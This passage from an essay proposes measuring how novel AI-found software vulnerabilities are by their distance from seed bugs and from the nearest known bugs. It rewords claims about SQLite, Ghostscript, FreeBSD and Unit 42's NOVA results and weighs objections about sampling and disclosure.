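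| Search effort | Both search passes, 12 hours, with a hit rate of 75% on 40 test pairs |
| Seed distance | 4 |
| Nearest-known distance | At most 1 |

The identifier matters most, because it lets readers look up the known bug and disagree with the step. If the reviewer has never measured the hit rate, its entry should be "not measured". If the search finds no near match, "We found no near match in these sources" is accurate, but "No similar bug was known" overstates the result.

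The full table can go in an appendix or a public database. A headline or abstract needs only a sentence or two, such as: "The system started from a loop error in the printing code (distance 4) and found a missing length check in `read_caption`. It worked from the fix for the same mistake in `read_author`, and that mistake is the nearest known bug we found (distance at most 1)."

### Three claims, reworded

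Google believed its SQLite discovery was the first publicly known case in which an AI agent had found a "previously unknown exploitable memory-safety issue" in widely used software, according to a statement that Rewterz's *SQLite Database Engine Zero-Day Vulnerability Discovered by Google’s AI Tool Big Sleep* (2024) quotes. "Previously unknown" rules out a public duplicate but leaves both distances open. A fuller version would be:

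> Big Sleep started from commit 1976c3f7 and found a memory-safety bug in SQLite's `seriesBestIndex` function, at a distance of 3 to 5 from that commit. The nearest known bug found in a limited search of SQLite's records from before 9 October 2024 was an overflow in the same extension, fixed in April 2023, at a distance of at most 3 from the new bug.

"At most 3" is a weak result here because the search was so limited and nobody has measured its hit rate. The final version should also include the commit number of the 2023 fix.

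For Ghostscript, the known bug belongs in the main sentence because the model worked from it:

Claude Opus 4.6 was not given a seed bug. It found an unprotected call in Ghostscript by reading an earlier security fix and looking for other places with the same problem. The new bug is at distance 1 or 2 from the one that fix repaired, so its distance from the nearest known bug is at most 2 if bugs fixed in public code changes count as known.

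Anthropic should add the earlier fix's commit number, since readers can't check the distance without it.

Anthropic's claim for FreeBSD was that Claude Mythos Preview "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" the bug. By "fully autonomously", Carlini and colleagues mean that no person took part after the initial request. That describes how much human help the model had, and a reader could easily take it as a claim about novelty too. The reworded version keeps the two apart:

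> Claude Mythos Preview was given FreeBSD's code but no known bug, and it found CVE-2026-4747 without further human help. The nearest known bug is CVE-2007-3999, the same missing length check in related MIT Kerberos code, at a distance of at most 1. Without a public log, outsiders can't tell whether the model used that earlier bug.

This version would disappoint anyone who wanted the discovery to be either unprecedented or worthless. It is also short enough for a press release.

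### Unit 42 and the 99.4%

*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that NOVA, an AI system from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. It describes 99.4% of them as "previously unreported".

A comparison with public sources matched 85 findings to published vulnerabilities, leaving 14,005, or 99.4%, unmatched. The percentage therefore concerns only duplicates (step 0) of public vulnerabilities. "Absent from public sources" is more accurate than "previously unreported" because another finder could have reported some of the bugs privately.

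Most of the 85 matches became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. At most 42 were therefore public on the discovery date, which raises the share of findings that were new then to at least 99.7%. Zou takes the overlap as a sign that many organisations are scanning the same software. Somebody else evidently found those bugs, but 85 matches aren't enough to tell how many organisations were looking.

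Zou doesn't describe how the team matched findings to public records or how often it missed a match. Still, the claim about duplicates would hold even if the search was fairly poor. If the team found only half the true matches, there would be 170 duplicates and 98.8% of the findings would be new. If it found only one in ten, about 94% would be new.

Some of the findings may also duplicate each other. Zou reports 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 "downstream exposures", in which an application can reach one of those flaws through its own code. If fixing the package removes the exposure, the flaw and the exposure count as one defect under the minimal-fix test. Zou doesn't make clear whether the 14,090 findings include these exposures. If they include all 4,141, at most 9,949 separate defects remain.

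The 99.4% figure doesn't measure near matches, because a bug counts as new whether it was copied from a function with a public fix or resembles nothing on record. Anywhere from none to all of the 14,005 could be variants of known bugs. The common categories Zou lists, such as missing access checks and unsafe file paths, have many public examples, so a careful search at step 2 would probably find a good number of matches.

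It is also unclear what seeds NOVA worked from. NOVA reviews each project's history before it looks for bugs. According to The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, a trade-press article written with AI assistance, a diagram of the system shows its first agent producing a file called "cve landscape". If that file lists the project's past vulnerabilities, later agents may have had many known bugs to work from. The DropTimes also notes that Unit 42 names no projects, so outsiders can't measure either distance.

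Unit 42's evidence supports this wording: "Of NOVA's 14,090 findings, 85 matched vulnerabilities in public sources when we checked. We have not measured how closely the other 14,005 resemble known bugs."

### Three objections

A reviewer can estimate how many of 14,090 findings have a near match among known bugs by checking a random sample of 200. At two hours each, the sample would take 400 hours, while checking every finding would take an impractical 28,180. If 120 of the 200 had a near match, the estimate for all the findings would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. The true share could be higher because the reviewer may miss some matches. If the reviewer finds a match for only 75% of the findings that have one, the true share would be about 80%.

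The report must state how the team chose the sample. When Carlini and colleagues checked the model's severity ratings on a sample of 198 reports, expert reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to these reviewers first, so the 198 may not represent the thousands that remain. A team measuring distance should draw findings at random from the whole list, and any bug it features in a headline should get its own search.

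Another objection, and a serious one, is that naming the nearest known bug could expose code that developers haven't patched. If a team had said, before FreeBSD released its fix, that an unnamed operating system had the same flaw as CVE-2007-3999, attackers would have known which old advisory to read and which function to look for. In such a case, the team should withhold the identifier, and perhaps the distance, until the fix is public.

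The team can still commit to its answer in advance. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of their reports on unpatched bugs and promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the bug. A hash keeps the report secret but lets anyone check later that the published document is the one that was hashed. A team could include the nearest known bug in its report before hashing it. Hashing the CVE number alone wouldn't keep it secret, because an outsider could hash every CVE number and see which one matches.

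Distances from a private reference set need similar care because they can reveal what the set contains. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023), Ganev and De Cristofaro show that someone can add a guessed record to synthetic data and learn from the change in the number of exact matches whether the real data contains that record. If maintainers told anyone who asked how far a bug was from the nearest one in their private tracker, people could submit guesses to work out which bugs the tracker contained.

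Novelty mostly doesn't matter for patching, because an old kind of mistake can do as much damage as a new one. FreeBSD's developers had to repair their function whether or not Kerberos had once had the same flaw, and it would have been wrong to delay the repair to measure a distance.

Novelty matters when someone uses a discovery to judge what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues say they turned to zero-days largely because tests on known vulnerabilities make it hard to distinguish new abilities from memory. The same concern applies to a zero-day at step 1 from a bug in the training data. A model that can extend old fixes to forgotten copies is very useful to defenders and dangerous in attackers' hands, but finding such a copy isn't evidence that the model can find a kind of mistake nobody has described before.
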